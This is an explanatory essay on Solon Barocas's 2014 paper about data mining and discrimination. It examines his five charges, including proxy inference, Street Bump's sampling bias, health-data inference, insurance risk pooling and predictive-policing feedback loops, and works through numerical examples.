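# Solon Barocas's "Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination" (2014)

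## The paper and the debate it entered

*Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* (2014), by Solon Barocas, is a short paper about the accusation that data mining discriminates. Data mining means finding statistical patterns in large datasets and using them to predict or decide things about people. By the early 2010s companies were using it to choose which credit cards to advertise to whom, and police departments to choose where to send patrols. Regulators, campaigners, scholars and journalists objected, but not all to the same thing. Barocas collected some of their statements and tried to work out what each speaker thought was wrong.

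Barocas was then a postdoctoral research associate at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which the university's computer science department and public policy school run jointly. His doctorate was in media, culture and communication, according to the biographical note with the testimony Barocas and Selbst (2015) prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. About two weeks before he gave the short paper, he and Andrew Selbst, a lawyer, had posted a long law article on the subject, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014).

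Barocas presented the paper in New York City on Sunday 24 August 2014, at a workshop attached to KDD, one of the main academic conferences on data mining. The workshop's programme (Data Ethics workshop 2014) lists it in the last session of talks, "Philosophical Themes in Data Ethics", with a paper from the Oxford Internet Institute on big data and the production of knowledge. The organisers accepted position papers, case studies and extended abstracts as well as ordinary research papers, which helps explain why the paper is a few pages long and has no data or experiment. Rob Munro (2014), one of the organisers, recommended the event to activists because many data scientists and engineers from technology companies attended KDD, so a speaker there could influence practice more directly than at a meeting of campaigners or officials.

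By then the accusation had reached the White House. President Obama had ordered a 90-day review of big data at the start of the year, and the resulting report warned of discriminatory effects. *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the NeurIPS notice for a workshop Barocas co-organised that December, recounts both the review and its warning.

### The basic terms

Lending gives a simple example of data mining. A bank has records of several thousand past loans, each with some facts about the borrower and a note of whether the borrower repaid. A program searches the records for combinations of facts that go with default, and the bank scores new applicants accordingly. Hajian (2013), in *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining*, a computer science dissertation, writes such a pattern as a rule, X → C, where X is a set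 of facts about a person and C is an outcome. The "confidence" of the rule is the share of the records containing X that also contain C:

confidence(X → C) = (number of records with both X and C) ÷ (number of records with X)

Suppose 200 of a bank's past borrowers were tenants who had recently changed jobs, and 50 of them defaulted. The rule "tenant with a new job → default" has a confidence of 50 ÷ 200, or 25%. If only 5% of all borrowers default, the bank has a commercial reason to charge the next such applicant more or to turn her away. It can do so without knowing why the 50 defaulted, even though three-quarters of the past borrowers in her position repaid.

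Whether the bank has discriminated depends on how discrimination is defined. US law starts with the protected class, a group that the law shields from discrimination based on a trait. Barocas traces the list of protected classes to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Later federal and state laws added age, pregnancy, disability, genetic information and sexual orientation, but the list does not include tenants or the poor.

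A proxy is a piece of information that stands in for another because the two are correlated. Hajian's example is the postal code, which can predict ethnicity very well where ethnic groups live apart. A bank that deletes ethnicity from its records but keeps the postal code may still sort applicants by ethnicity, intentionally or not.

American lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a loan officer refuses an applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected class more than others without adequate justification. If a lender requires ten years of unbroken employment, the rule doesn't mention sex, but it may exclude more women than men, and the lender would then have to show a good reason for it.

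There are several ways to measure such a gap. If a bank refuses 30 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men, the difference in refusal rates is 10 percentage points, women's refusal rate is 1.5 times men's, and women's acceptance rate is 0.875 of men's (70 ÷ 80). Hajian reports that British law mostly uses the difference, that the EU's Court of Justice puts more emphasis on the ratio of refusal rates, and that American courts mainly look at the ratio of acceptance rates. The choice of measure changes which of a bank's rules rank as the most discriminatory.

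The legal terms are based on two ideas of fairness. Procedural fairness requires that decisions be made without prejudice, bias or avoidable error. Distributive justice requires that the resulting shares of benefits and burdens be fair. A lender with honest staff, complete data and an accurate model might satisfy procedural fairness and still refuse most applicants from a poor district. Someone who cares about distribution may have a serious complaint against that lender.

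### Method and structure

Barocas quotes commentators and asks what each one counts as discrimination, how data mining is supposed to cause it, and which principle or policy it violates. Few commentators spell this out, so he reconstructs their answers. The main part of the paper has five sections, one for each kind of accusation that data mining discriminates.

| Charge | What counts as discrimination | How it arises | Why it is wrong |
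|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring protected traits | Deliberately disadvantaging members of a protected class | A firm guesses race or religion from a proxy such as musical taste | It is prejudice, and the inference hides it from the law |
| Statistical bias | Serving poor and protected groups worse, without intent | Some people or places are under-represented in the data (sampling bias) | Errors fall unequally on people already at a disadvantage |
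| Faulty inference | Acting on a wrong conclusion about any individual | A firm reads too much into a thin trail of online activity | The decision is mistaken |
| Overly precise inference | Sorting people by risks that the firm has judged correctly | Firms obtain or infer revealing facts about health or money | It undermines risk pooling, the sharing of the cost of misfortune across people whose risks differ or are unknown |
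| Shifting where data is gathered | Disproportionate scrutiny of some areas and groups | Police patrol where a model predicts crime and so record more crime there (a feedback loop) | Scrutiny may cease to match the real rates of crime |

In his closing section, Barocas reduces the five charges to three ways data mining can give rise to discrimination: conscious intent to disadvantage a protected class, avoidable errors in the data mining process, and the greater power of discernment that data mining gives decision-makers. He says that objections to intent and error appeal to procedural fairness, while objections to discernment appeal to distributive justice, because inequality can persist even when nobody is prejudiced or mistaken. He does not assign the five charges to these headings one by one, and the feedback loop is hard to place because it starts with a rational use of predictions and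 ends in biased data.

The paper can establish that people made a certain kind of criticism, but not how many did, because Barocas calls his material a selection and states no rule for choosing it. He quotes or reports eight commentators, from ten articles, blog posts and speeches published between 2011 and 2013, four of them in *The New York Times*. Three of the eight were serving or former senior officials of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. Barocas calls the complaint about faulty inferences "exceedingly common among privacy and consumer advocates", but of the four people he cites for it, two came from the FTC and one was a reporter.

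Barocas also takes the views of four of the eight commentators from journalists' reports, and two of those are in the reporter's summary rather than the speaker's own words. This is awkward for a study of what people mean by a word. His abstract says the charges are "all expressed in the language of discrimination", but only three of the passages he quotes use "discrimination" or a related word, and newspaper reporters wrote all three. The other speakers talk of civil rights, inequities, wrong judgments or prejudices. Some of the inconsistency Barocas finds in the term may therefore come from his decision to apply it to all these complaints.

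Barocas introduces none of the eight as a practising data miner, though one chairs a series of industry conferences. The people who build the models made up much of the audience at KDD, but none of them appears in the paper to dispute a charge or describe how they would address it.

### The technical work already under way

Data miners had already been working on discrimination for at least six years. *Discrimination aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) showed that removing the protected trait from the data does not guarantee a non-discriminatory result when the trait can be inferred from background knowledge, such as who lives in which district. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini note in a later version that they had presented this work at KDD. In 2013 Hajian reviewed methods for finding discrimination in past decisions and four strategies for preventing it: altering the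 training data, changing the learning algorithm, editing the finished model, and correcting its predictions when the model is used. Some of these researchers had also sought out lawyers, and *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues, 2011) set out a joint research programme for the two professions.

Barocas assesses none of this. The only computer science paper among his nineteen references is *Fairness Through Awareness*, by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), which he cites in its 2012 conference version. He uses it for the legal point that steering members of a protected class towards worse financial products could be illegal. Dwork and colleagues make this point in passing in their introduction. They describe a press report about a credit card company that used tracking data to decide which cards to show first-time visitors to its website, and they call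 steering minorities into less advantageous credit offers illegal.

Their main contribution is a definition of fairness that a computer can enforce. It requires a measure of how similar any two people are for the task at hand, written d(x, y), where 0 means alike and 1 means entirely different. The classifier M gives each person a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes. It is fair if, for every pair of people,

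D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, for instance, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Subject to that constraint, the lender may pursue its own interests as far as it likes.

Whether a decision is fair then depends on who counts as similar. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the similarity measure is one of the hardest parts of their framework, and they suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. A regulator who cared only about accurate prediction would choose a different measure from one who wanted to offset past disadvantage, and the mathematics works equally well with either. Barocas's questions about which principle is at stake bear directly on that choice, although he does not draw the connection.

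### The complaint about vagueness

Barocas presents his survey as an answer to critics. He writes that scholars had begun to express alarm at "chronically underspecified claims" of discrimination, and he cites one source for this, *Privacy and Big Data* (2013), an essay by Polonetsky and Tene, two specialists in privacy law and policy. The essay mentions discrimination only in passing, as one of several things that privacy advocates fear. Polonetsky and Tene mainly complain that the debate examines the risks of big data methodically but its benefits haphazardly, which is nearly the opposite of what Barocas cites them for. They propose that anyone weighing a project should ask who gains from it, what kind of gain it is and how certain it is.

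A more likely source is a second article by the same pair from the same year, *Judged by the Tin Man* (Tene and Polonetsky, 2013), on individual rights under automated analysis. Polonetsky summarised the argument in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Big Data*. They held that a fixation on the machine distracts from ethical dilemmas, such as privacy, fairness and discrimination, for which humans must answer. They asked policymakers for agreed guidelines, including criteria for identifying unethical conduct and categories of privacy and non-privacy harms. Their request for categories suggests that existing complaints lack them. But Polonetsky does not directly state in the summary that charges of discrimination are too vague, and Barocas may have sharpened a general unease into a more definite position than theirs.

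Dwork and Mulligan (2013), who shared the critics' worries about data mining, made the clearest demand for precision. In *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair*, written for the same symposium as Polonetsky and Tene's paper, their first recommendation was to "carefully unpack and model the problems attributed to big data". They wanted this because policymakers and engineers kept offering privacy controls and transparency as remedies, which do little about discrimination. A classification can disadvantage people whether or not they consented to the use of their data. Privacy rules can even make matters worse. In one of Dwork and Mulligan's examples, a shop gives discounts to customers who buy free weights and men's shirts. The rule looks innocuous but favours men, and nobody can detect this without data on the customers' sex.

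Barocas does not cite that essay, though his paper does part of what it recommends. He responds to the charge of vagueness by arguing that the disagreement is much older than data mining. Lawyers have argued for decades over which principle of fairness anti-discrimination law should enforce, and philosophers have not settled the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* lists what discrimination is, and whether it is wrong by definition, among its contested questions. Barocas reasons that if the experts disagree, it is unfair to dismiss journalists and officials for using the word in several senses.

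This is a good defence against the charge that the accusers were merely careless or borrowed a powerful word for effect. It is weaker against the demand that each accuser say which wrong they mean, because a dispute among lawyers does not excuse a speaker from taking a side in it. Barocas largely concedes this, since he expects that moving back and forth between procedural fairness and distributive justice will become harder as people notice that the two call for different policies.

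## Discrimination as prejudice or error

### Guessing race from musical taste

Alistair Croll, who chaired a series of industry conferences on big data, made the charge closest to the everyday meaning of discrimination. Croll (2012), in *Big data is our generation's civil rights issue*, began with the falling cost of analysis. When analysis was expensive, companies had to decide what they wanted to know before collecting data. Now they collect data first and think of questions later, so customers who provide information for one purpose can't tell what else a company will do with it. A listener might expect a company to use her music history to suggest songs, but the company could use it to guess her race and refuse her a loan.

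Croll took the method from a 2010 blog post by the dating site OkCupid, whose staff had identified words that one race or sex used often and others seldom used. He proposed doing the reverse, inferring the group from the words. Such guesses can be accurate. Suppose, for example, that 200 of a lender's 1,000 applicants are black, and that 60% of them like a certain singer, compared with 5% of the other applicants. The singer then has 120 black fans and 40 others, so a lender who assumes that every fan is black will be right 75% of the time (120 ÷ 160). If a second singer has the same pattern of fans, and liking one is unrelated to liking the other within each group, the lender will be right about 97% of the time for applicants who like both.

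Real behaviour does reveal traits of this kind. Researchers found in 2013 that people's Facebook likes could predict their sexual orientation and political affiliation, among other things. In a 2018 survey by the Pew Research Center (2019), 84% of social media users thought the platforms could easily work out their race or ethnicity, and 65% thought the same of their religious beliefs. Those figures don't measure how accurate the platforms are, and over a quarter of the Facebook users who had been given a political label by the company called it inaccurate.

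Barocas explains why Croll was worried even though American law already forbade lenders to refuse a loan because of race. Such laws are usually enforced by keeping the protected trait from the decision-maker or banning its explicit use. Both methods work only if the lender has no other way of learning the trait. A lender who can infer race from music doesn't have to ask about it, and an inspector would find the applicant's songs in the file instead of their race. Barocas still attributes the discrimination in this case to the prejudiced person who chooses to find out an applicant's race and act on it, and treats data mining as only the tool.

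*Big Data and civil rights*, a blog post written in reply to Croll, goes further and denies that there is a new civil rights problem. According to the post, the conduct was already illegal and the hard part was always proving it. Data mining might make that easier, because data and algorithms leave a more concrete trail than an unspoken prejudice. The post is right about the law. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of a textbook that Barocas later co-wrote, describes the law as just as applicable when the decision-maker uses machine learning. Musical taste might even be an easy proxy to attack in court, since a lender would struggle to explain what songs have to do with repayment. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a legal analysis named after a Supreme Court case on college admissions, asks how anyone could credibly claim innocence in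 using a variable that conspicuously tracks race but does little for a lawful goal.

The point about proof is weaker, because records of a decision help only people who can see them. A second reply to Croll, the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Asking the right questions*, observes that nobody notices the offers they do not get. An applicant who never sees the better loan has no reason to sue, and so never gets the chance to demand the lender's records.

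The Oxford reply also treats inferring someone's race as at most a privacy issue, since people would hardly mind a computer knowing their secrets if they were sure that nobody would ever act on them or judge them. On this view, the wrong lies in what a person or institution does next. The reply adds, however, that once an institution can react to what it infers, people may become wary of what they say or even think, so inference can do some harm before anyone is turned away.

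One of the Oxford examples is hard to reconcile with Barocas's view of data mining as a mere tool. A lender trains a model to estimate how desirable an applicant is, and the model comes to infer race from other facts and use it, although no programmer told it to. Nobody in this case has the conscious prejudice that Barocas describes. Withholding race from the model does not help, and *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, reports a consensus on this point. Barocas is right about the lender Croll imagined, who sets out to learn people's race, but the same proxies can lead a model to discriminate even when the lender has no such aim.

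Shortly before the passage Barocas quotes, in the version of the post that O'Reilly Radar published, Croll writes that personalization "is another word for discrimination" and tells of a man named Johnson whose credit limit American Express had lowered. One of the company's reasons was that other customers who used their cards where he had recently shopped had a poor repayment history. Nobody at American Express needed to know Johnson's race or dislike him, because the company was judging him by other people's conduct. The FTC warned of this risk in a 2016 report on big data, which described people "mistakenly denied opportunities based on the actions of others".

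Croll tells this story just after describing redlining, the banks' practice of restricting loans in certain areas. Choice of shop could well be a proxy for neighbourhood and so for race, though he offers no evidence that it was in Johnson's case. Yet he calls tailored credit limits and car insurance based on driver profiles a civil rights issue. Barocas's summary, that Croll fears protected classes will be purposefully disadvantaged, fits the example about music but not the whole post.

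### Street Bump and unequal reporting

Kate Crawford, then a visiting professor at MIT, described a harm that nobody intends. In *The Hidden Biases in Big Data*, written for Harvard Business Review, she criticized "data fundamentalism", the belief that massive datasets always reflect objective truth. Her best-known counterexample is Street Bump, an app that Boston developed to find potholes.

A driver starts the app and leaves the phone on the dashboard or in a cup holder. The phone's motion sensor registers each jolt, GPS records the location, and the phone sends both to a server. Software there filters out speed bumps, which push a car up first, whereas potholes make it drop first. MPR News' *Potholes?* (2012) reported that the system also required at least three people to hit a bump in the same spot before it recognised a pothole.

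Crawford's objection was that poorer people are less likely to own smartphones, so poorer districts would send in fewer reports and might get fewer repairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two districts have 100 potholes each and that 20 drivers hit each pothole in a week. In District A 80% of drivers own a smartphone, in District B 40%, and in both a quarter of owners run the app. The share of drivers who can report a jolt, p, is then 20% in A and 10% in B. If drivers' use of the app is independent, the chance that at least three of the 20 are running it is

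1 − (1 − p)²⁰ − 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ − 190p²(1 − p)¹⁸

where the three subtracted terms are the chances that none, one or two of them are.

| Invented example | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual potholes | 100 | 100 |
| Drivers who own a smartphone | 80% | 40% |
| Drivers running the app | 20% | 10% |
| Potholes found if one report is enough | 99 | 88 |
| Potholes found if three reports are needed | 79 | 32 |

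If the city repairs every pothole on its list and no others, 21 remain in District A and 68 in District B. Most of the gap comes from the three-report rule, which is meant to prevent false alarms. An official who compared the number of listed potholes in each district without considering phone ownership would conclude that District A had the worse roads. Knowing the ownership figures would allow the official to correct for them, which helps explain why Barocas counts sampling bias among the "seemingly avoidable" errors.

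Barocas accurately reports Crawford's main point, that a city can underserve the poor and protected classes without anyone intending to. But he leaves out her concern for older people. *Street Bumps, Big Data, and Educational Inequality* (Reich, 2013) quotes a talk in which she also worried about areas with many older residents, who were less likely to own smartphones. Age is on Barocas's list of legally protected traits, so the omission slightly understates her case.

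Crawford was making a prediction when she said in the talk that "we might see a future" in which wealthy, younger areas got more attention, and Barocas likewise writes of what "would likely" happen. Later writers dropped the conditional. Gent's *Beware of the gaps in Big Data* reports that the system had found a disproportionate number of potholes in wealthier neighbourhoods, and *FTC Issues Long-Awaited "Big Data" Report*, by the law firm WilmerHale, relays the FTC's account that the app's team had realised its data were unrepresentative.

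There is little sign that anyone measured the skew. Reich thought that a map on the Street Bump site would support Crawford's concern to people who knew where different groups lived in Boston, but a map of reports can't show how many potholes went unreported. The City of Boston's *Street Bump* page says that sunken manhole covers turned up four times as often as potholes, that the city and the utility companies fixed 1,250 of the worst, and that false positives were below 10%, but it doesn't compare neighbourhoods. The Boston Globe reported that data from one test came from city employees, whom officials had asked to switch on the app whenever they drove. For those data, residents' phone ownership would have mattered much less than where the employees went. Crawford's mechanism is plausible, but Street Bump is more useful as an illustration of how such a bias could arise than as evidence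 that it did.

More recent work on Boston has looked at 311, the city's service for reporting problems by phone or app. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems*, the economist Khahlil Louisy compared 14 years of reports from one neighbourhood, Jamaica Plain, with a survey by a vehicle carrying cameras and laser sensors. Residents made 187,408 reports, and the vehicle detected 4,856 pavement defects. In a sample of 1,000 reports, only 79 had a detected defect within 50 metres.

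That number is weak evidence about unequal reporting. Only 13,896 of the residents' reports, about 7%, were requests to repair potholes, and many of the rest concerned things like parking and rubbish that a pavement survey would not record. The survey also captured conditions at only one time, so it missed anything that crews had repaired in the previous 14 years. Louisy's other comparison is more relevant to Crawford's worry. After Boston launched a new 311 app in 2015, reports rose by 234.5% in Jamaica Plain and by 82.3% across the city. Louisy attributes the difference to Jamaica Plain's residents being younger, better educated and more comfortable with technology than Bostonians in general. This is consistent with an app amplifying some districts more than others, but a test would need to compare reports with actual defects in a poorer neighbourhood, which he did not do.

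A 2023 trial, described in the City of Boston's *Automated Pothole Detection*, came closer to repeating the Street Bump experiment. Mercedes-Benz supplied the locations of jolts that its cars' suspension systems had registered. Each neighbourhood's share of the car reports was similar to its share of 311 reports, although one might expect the owners of such cars to favour wealthy districts. Compared with 311 reports, the car reports came less from small one-way streets and more from large, fast roads, where 311 reports are rare. The similarity in neighbourhood shares is mildly reassuring, although the two sources could agree because they share a bias.

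Crawford's prediction also depends on the city sending its crews where the data show damage. The economists Currier, Glaeser and Kreindler found that road roughness modestly predicted later resurfacing in New York City but did not predict it in three other cities. Resurfacing is a bigger job than filling a pothole, but if cities only loosely match repairs to damage, biased data may do less harm than the example suggests, and improving the data may also help less.

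### The deep fat fryer

Street Bump's errors fall on particular districts, but David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, was concerned with errors that could affect anyone, whether or not they were poor or belonged to a protected class. In an example Barocas takes from a 2013 *New York Times* article by Steve Lohr, a person spends a few hours researching deep fat fryers online. She may be looking for a gift for a friend or writing a report for cooking school, but a data miner takes the search as a sign of an unhealthy habit, and the prediction reaches a health insurer or an employer.

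Health companies have since shown interest in this kind of clue. ProPublica's 2018 investigation *Health Insurers Are Vacuuming Up Details About You* described insurers combining information from data brokers with medical records. WABE, a public radio station that carried the story, listed race, marital status, television habits and purchases of plus-size clothing among the facts that insurers and brokers used to predict health costs. Salespeople for Optum, one of the companies involved, told the reporter they weren't allowed to discuss how the company used the information.

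An inference like the one about the fryer can fail in two ways, which Barocas does not separate. One is that the pattern itself may be false. In *The Age of Big Data*, Lohr (2012) quotes the statistician Trevor Hastie, who warns that when people look for a needle in huge haystacks of data, "many bits of straw look like needles". If an analyst tests 1,000 kinds of online behaviour that have no connection with health, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of passing by luck, about 50 will pass. An insurer can reduce this kind of mistake by testing those signals on new data.

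But the pattern may also be true in general and wrong about a particular person. People who search for fryers might really have worse diets on average, and the cooking student would still be an exception. Testing on new data doesn't help her, because the pattern will hold there too.

Edith Ramirez, who chaired the FTC, raised this second problem in *The Privacy Challenges of Big Data* (2013), a speech given in Aspen. She warned of "data determinism", in which firms judge people by what correlations suggest they may do. She accepted that a company with a correct algorithm would generally make the right decision, and that it might tolerate an error rate of one in ten or one in a hundred. For a firm with a million customers, even the lower rate puts 10,000 people in the wrong category, and the result may feel to them like "arbitrariness-by-algorithm". Human decisions contain errors too, so Ramirez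 did not want companies to stop making decisions this way. She asked for transparency, oversight and a way for the people affected to get mistakes corrected. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already gave consumers rights to see and correct data where it applied, for instance when a lender relied on a credit bureau.

Barocas writes that Ramirez expressed "the exact same sentiment" as Vladeck, and that for both of them the legitimacy of a decision rests "rather narrowly" on its apparent accuracy. Her speech contradicts this, because in the same passage she said that companies must, at the very least, make sure their algorithms do not accidentally classify people by race, ethnic background, gender or sexual orientation. She described these as categories that society has decided, by law or ethics, not to use, and she did not make the rule depend on whether the classifications were accurate. Her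 concern with accidental classification is also similar to Crawford's worry about harm without intent.

The evidence for the other two speakers is thin. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told *USA Today* that tracking data can reveal a person's politics, religion, sexuality or health, and that there are "all sorts of ways to form wrong judgments about people". Barocas takes him to be moving from accurate inferences to inaccurate ones. That is a natural reading, but "wrong" could also mean unjust, and the first half of the remark concerns private facts that firms infer correctly. Eckersley may also have been thinking mainly of privacy, since the article for which he was interviewed, Acohido's *Facebook Privacy* (2011), is about Facebook's log of the web pages its members had visited in the previous 90 days.

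Barocas leaves out the end of a sentence from Lohr's newspaper article, "privacy advocates warn", and so presents the advocates' warning as Lohr's own position. The sentence says that a model might draw an "unfair or discriminatory" inference, affecting the products, loans and health insurance a person is offered.

### Whether prejudice is a kind of error

The missing phrase matters because Barocas builds an argument on that sentence. It distinguishes "unfair" from "discriminatory", and he supposes that Lohr reserves the second word for decisions based on membership of a protected class. Barocas reasons that Lohr would presumably regard such decisions as mistaken too, because race or religion should have no justifiable relevance to a loan or an insurance policy, or at least far less than other facts have. If so, Croll's complaint is a special case of the complaint about the fryer, and both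 involve "spurious reasoning". Barocas infers a great deal from the word "or" in a sentence that paraphrases unnamed advocates.

The idea that better data would correct both prejudice and error deserves consideration. Much prejudice does consist of false beliefs, such as a loan officer's belief that members of some group do not pay their debts. Where a trait does predict default, it may do so only because it is a proxy for something else, such as low income, and a lender who measured income directly would no longer need the trait.

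The view of discrimination as error fails when a protected trait remains predictive. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* gives the example of a bank whose model predicts higher default rates for divorced people, although the law forbids refusing loans because of marital status. Suppose, with invented figures, that 8% of divorced borrowers and 4% of married borrowers default, and that the gap remains after the bank accounts for income and past repayment. If the bank rejects applicants because they are divorced, it makes no statistical mistake but still breaks the law. Using a proxy, such as a recent change of surname, would not make the reasoning any more spurious, and it would not excuse the bank if it chose the proxy to exclude divorced people.

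Lenders misjudge some individuals whenever they judge by category. The bank that refuses divorced applicants is wrong about the 92 in every 100 who would have repaid, and the bank described earlier, which turned away tenants with new jobs, would have misjudged three-quarters of them. If misjudging individuals were the only objection, refusing people for a change of job would be at least as bad as refusing them for a divorce, but the law treats the two very differently.

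Croll's own example doesn't fit the theory either. His lender does harm by guessing race correctly, and a more accurate model would let it refuse more of the people it wanted to avoid, even if it fully expected them to repay. Ramirez's idea that society has decided not to use certain categories explains what is wrong in both cases without requiring a mistake in either. Barocas does not commit himself to the reduction. He writes only that Lohr's words "would seem to suggest" it, and his closing list keeps prejudice and error separate.

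## Discrimination through accurate and self-confirming predictions

### True details about health and money

An insurer might correctly infer that the person who searched for deep fat fryers has an unhealthy diet. Barocas thinks that Julie Brill, then an FTC commissioner, would still object. In his reading, she believes that firms can wrong people by acting on correct information about their health or finances, whether or not those people belong to a protected class.

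Barocas's main evidence is a sentence from a newspaper article, *F.T.C. Member Starts 'Reclaim Your Name' Campaign for Personal Data* (Singer, 2013). Singer wrote that "federal regulators and privacy advocates" had long warned that data mining could discriminate on the basis of sensitive details. This is Singer's description of regulators in general, but Barocas drops "and privacy advocates" without marking the cut, which makes the sentence sound more like Brill's own position. In the article, the preceding sentence is a complaint that most data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal details, do not let consumers see their records and correct errors, and the passage contains no claim that the details are true.

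Brill's speeches support Barocas better. In *Reclaim Your Name* (2013), the speech Singer was reporting on, Brill described how the retailer Target used purchases to work out which customers were pregnant and when their babies were due. She said that other companies could predict diabetes, cancer or mental illness in the same way, and that one broker reportedly already sold the names, addresses and medication lists of people with such conditions. She worried that firms would use this information to judge people without telling them, that data breaches would expose it, and that people would lose their sense of privacy and autonomy. All of these harms can occur even when the information is right. Brill also gave the industry's answer, that a health prediction might help someone avoid a disease or control its symptoms, and called it compelling.

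In a footnote, Barocas admits that this kind of case need not involve data mining, because a firm that already has someone's medical details doesn't need to infer them. He keeps it because accurate inferences would raise the same worry. He could have conceded less, since Brill's earlier speech *Big Data, Big Issues* (2012), which he cites in that footnote, includes clear cases of inference. She asked whether an employer might use a shop's pregnancy prediction when deciding on a promotion, and mentioned press reports that life insurers were estimating life expectancy from purchases. The pregnancy case causes Barocas a different problem. Pregnancy is on his own list of protected traits, so an employer who acted on the prediction would be doing much the same as Croll's lender who guesses race from music.

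Brill's remedy also works better against errors than against accurate information. In the closing part of the 2013 speech, which the blog post *FTC Reclaim Your Name initiative* (2013) reproduces, she proposed letting consumers see what brokers hold, opt out of its use in marketing, and correct mistakes in information that affects credit, insurance or jobs. A woman whose insurer charges her more because of a real illness could inspect her file and find nothing to correct. Barocas notes that Brill talks mostly about awareness and control, but he argues that risk pooling is the more substantial issue at stake.

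### The insurance pool

Barocas takes this argument from a second blog post by Croll, *New Ethics for a New World* (2012). Croll wrote that welfare and insurance exist because nobody can tell what will happen. He expected that as predictions improve, people will be less willing to "share our fates with others", and he called this perhaps the biggest threat of a data-driven world.

Suppose 100 people buy health insurance for a year. Ninety have expected costs of 1,000 each, and ten have expected costs of 11,000 each. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone 2,000 to cover the total of 90 × 1,000 + 10 × 11,000 = 200,000, leaving aside its expenses and profit. Once it can tell them apart, it can charge the ninety 1,000 each and the ten 11,000 each. The insurer has made no error, and the ten may have no protected trait in common.

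Competition can force this change even on an insurer that prefers a single price. A rival with better data could offer the low-risk members a policy for slightly more than 1,000. As they left, the price for everyone who stayed would rise.

| Low-risk members left | High-risk members left | Total expected cost | Price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| 45 | 10 | 155,000 | 2,818 |
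| 10 | 10 | 120,000 | 6,000 |
| 0 | 10 | 110,000 | 11,000 |

Predictions would have to become far better than this to end insurance altogether. If each low-risk member has a 1 in 50 chance of needing an operation that costs 50,000, the members still have good reason to share the cost, because none of them knows who will need the operation. They would have nothing to insure only if predictions could identify that person.

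Better data need not break up the pool, since a government can make everyone join or forbid insurers to use certain facts. But Croll also expects support for sharing risk to weaken once people know whether they are likely to gain or lose. That is plausible, but the passage Barocas quotes gives no evidence for it, and healthy people may go on supporting a common scheme because they expect to grow old or have relatives who are ill. Barocas suggests that Brill was thinking along similar lines, but Brill does not mention risk pooling in the 2012 speech Barocas cites.

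There is a serious case for charging people according to their risk. Insurers did so long before data mining, and Brill herself pointed out that actuaries had used demographics to set life and car insurance rates for decades. In the example, each low-risk member of the pool pays 1,000 more than her expected cost, and each high-risk member receives a subsidy of 9,000. Some low-risk members may be poorer than the high-risk members they subsidize. Prices that follow risk can also encourage caution, as when a driver slows down to keep his premium low. If the public wants to help the ten high-risk members, it could do so through taxes, which can reflect people's ability to pay.

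The incentive argument does not apply to someone with an inherited disease, who can't lower her premium by behaving differently. Risks may also reflect earlier disadvantages. Leaving malice aside, Gandy (2011) argued in *Consumer Protection in Cyberspace* that statistical discrimination adds to the disadvantages people already have because of their race, class or gender. He treated this damage as an externality, a cost that, like pollution, falls on people outside a transaction. If some of the ten can't afford 11,000 and go without insurance, their relatives or a public hospital may pay for their treatment, while the insurer and its low-risk customers pay nothing extra.

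Gandy shows that a price can match risk exactly and still do harm, but he does not measure the harm, so a regulator can't use his argument to decide which markets should keep a common price. The case for pooling is strongest where people did not choose their risk and cannot do without the product. It is weaker for risk that comes from a bad diet, which is partly a choice. Public subsidies would address much of Gandy's complaint, but they depend on the willingness to share that Croll expects to decline.

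### Predictions that confirm themselves

The law professor Jason Schultz was concerned with predictions that come to look accurate because people act on them. When *The New York Times* asked him about predictive policing in 2013, he said it "kind of reinforces its own data by redirecting resources to those areas".

As Barocas reconstructs the argument, the police send more patrols to areas where the software predicts crime, which leaves fewer for other areas. They are then more likely to catch an offender in a heavily patrolled area than someone who commits the same crime elsewhere. The extra arrests enter the records and give the police a reason to send still more patrols to the same areas. In time, the scrutiny an area receives may no longer match its actual crime rate.

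Barocas adds that some people consider disproportionate police attention discriminatory in itself, citing Bernard Harcourt's *Against Prediction* (2007). On this view, unequal attention is objectionable even if race plays no part in it. The charge becomes more traditional when many members of protected classes live in the heavily patrolled areas, because they then run a greater risk of arrest than other people who commit the same crimes.

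Barocas takes the idea that acting on a prediction can help to confirm it from Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), a book on how financial models shape markets. The parallel with policing is only partial. Traders who rely on a model can move the prices it describes, but extra patrols lead police to discover more drug offences without causing more people to carry drugs. Recorded crime then matches the prediction, although actual crime may stay the same or fall.

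### Two districts with equal crime

Whether scrutiny keeps growing depends on how the police use their records. Suppose two districts have equal crime, District A starts with 60% of the patrols and District B with 40%, and police detect crimes in proportion to patrols. A will then account for 60% of recorded crimes. If the police allocate patrols in proportion to those records, A's share will stay at 60% in every round. If they allocate patrols in proportion to the square of each district's recorded crime, A's share will rise to 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69%, in the next round and about 83.5% in the one after.

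| Allocation rule | A's share at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of recorded crime | 60% | 55.1% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| In proportion to recorded crime | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Square of recorded crime | 60% | 69.2% | 83.5% | 96.2% |
| All patrols to the area with most recorded crime | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

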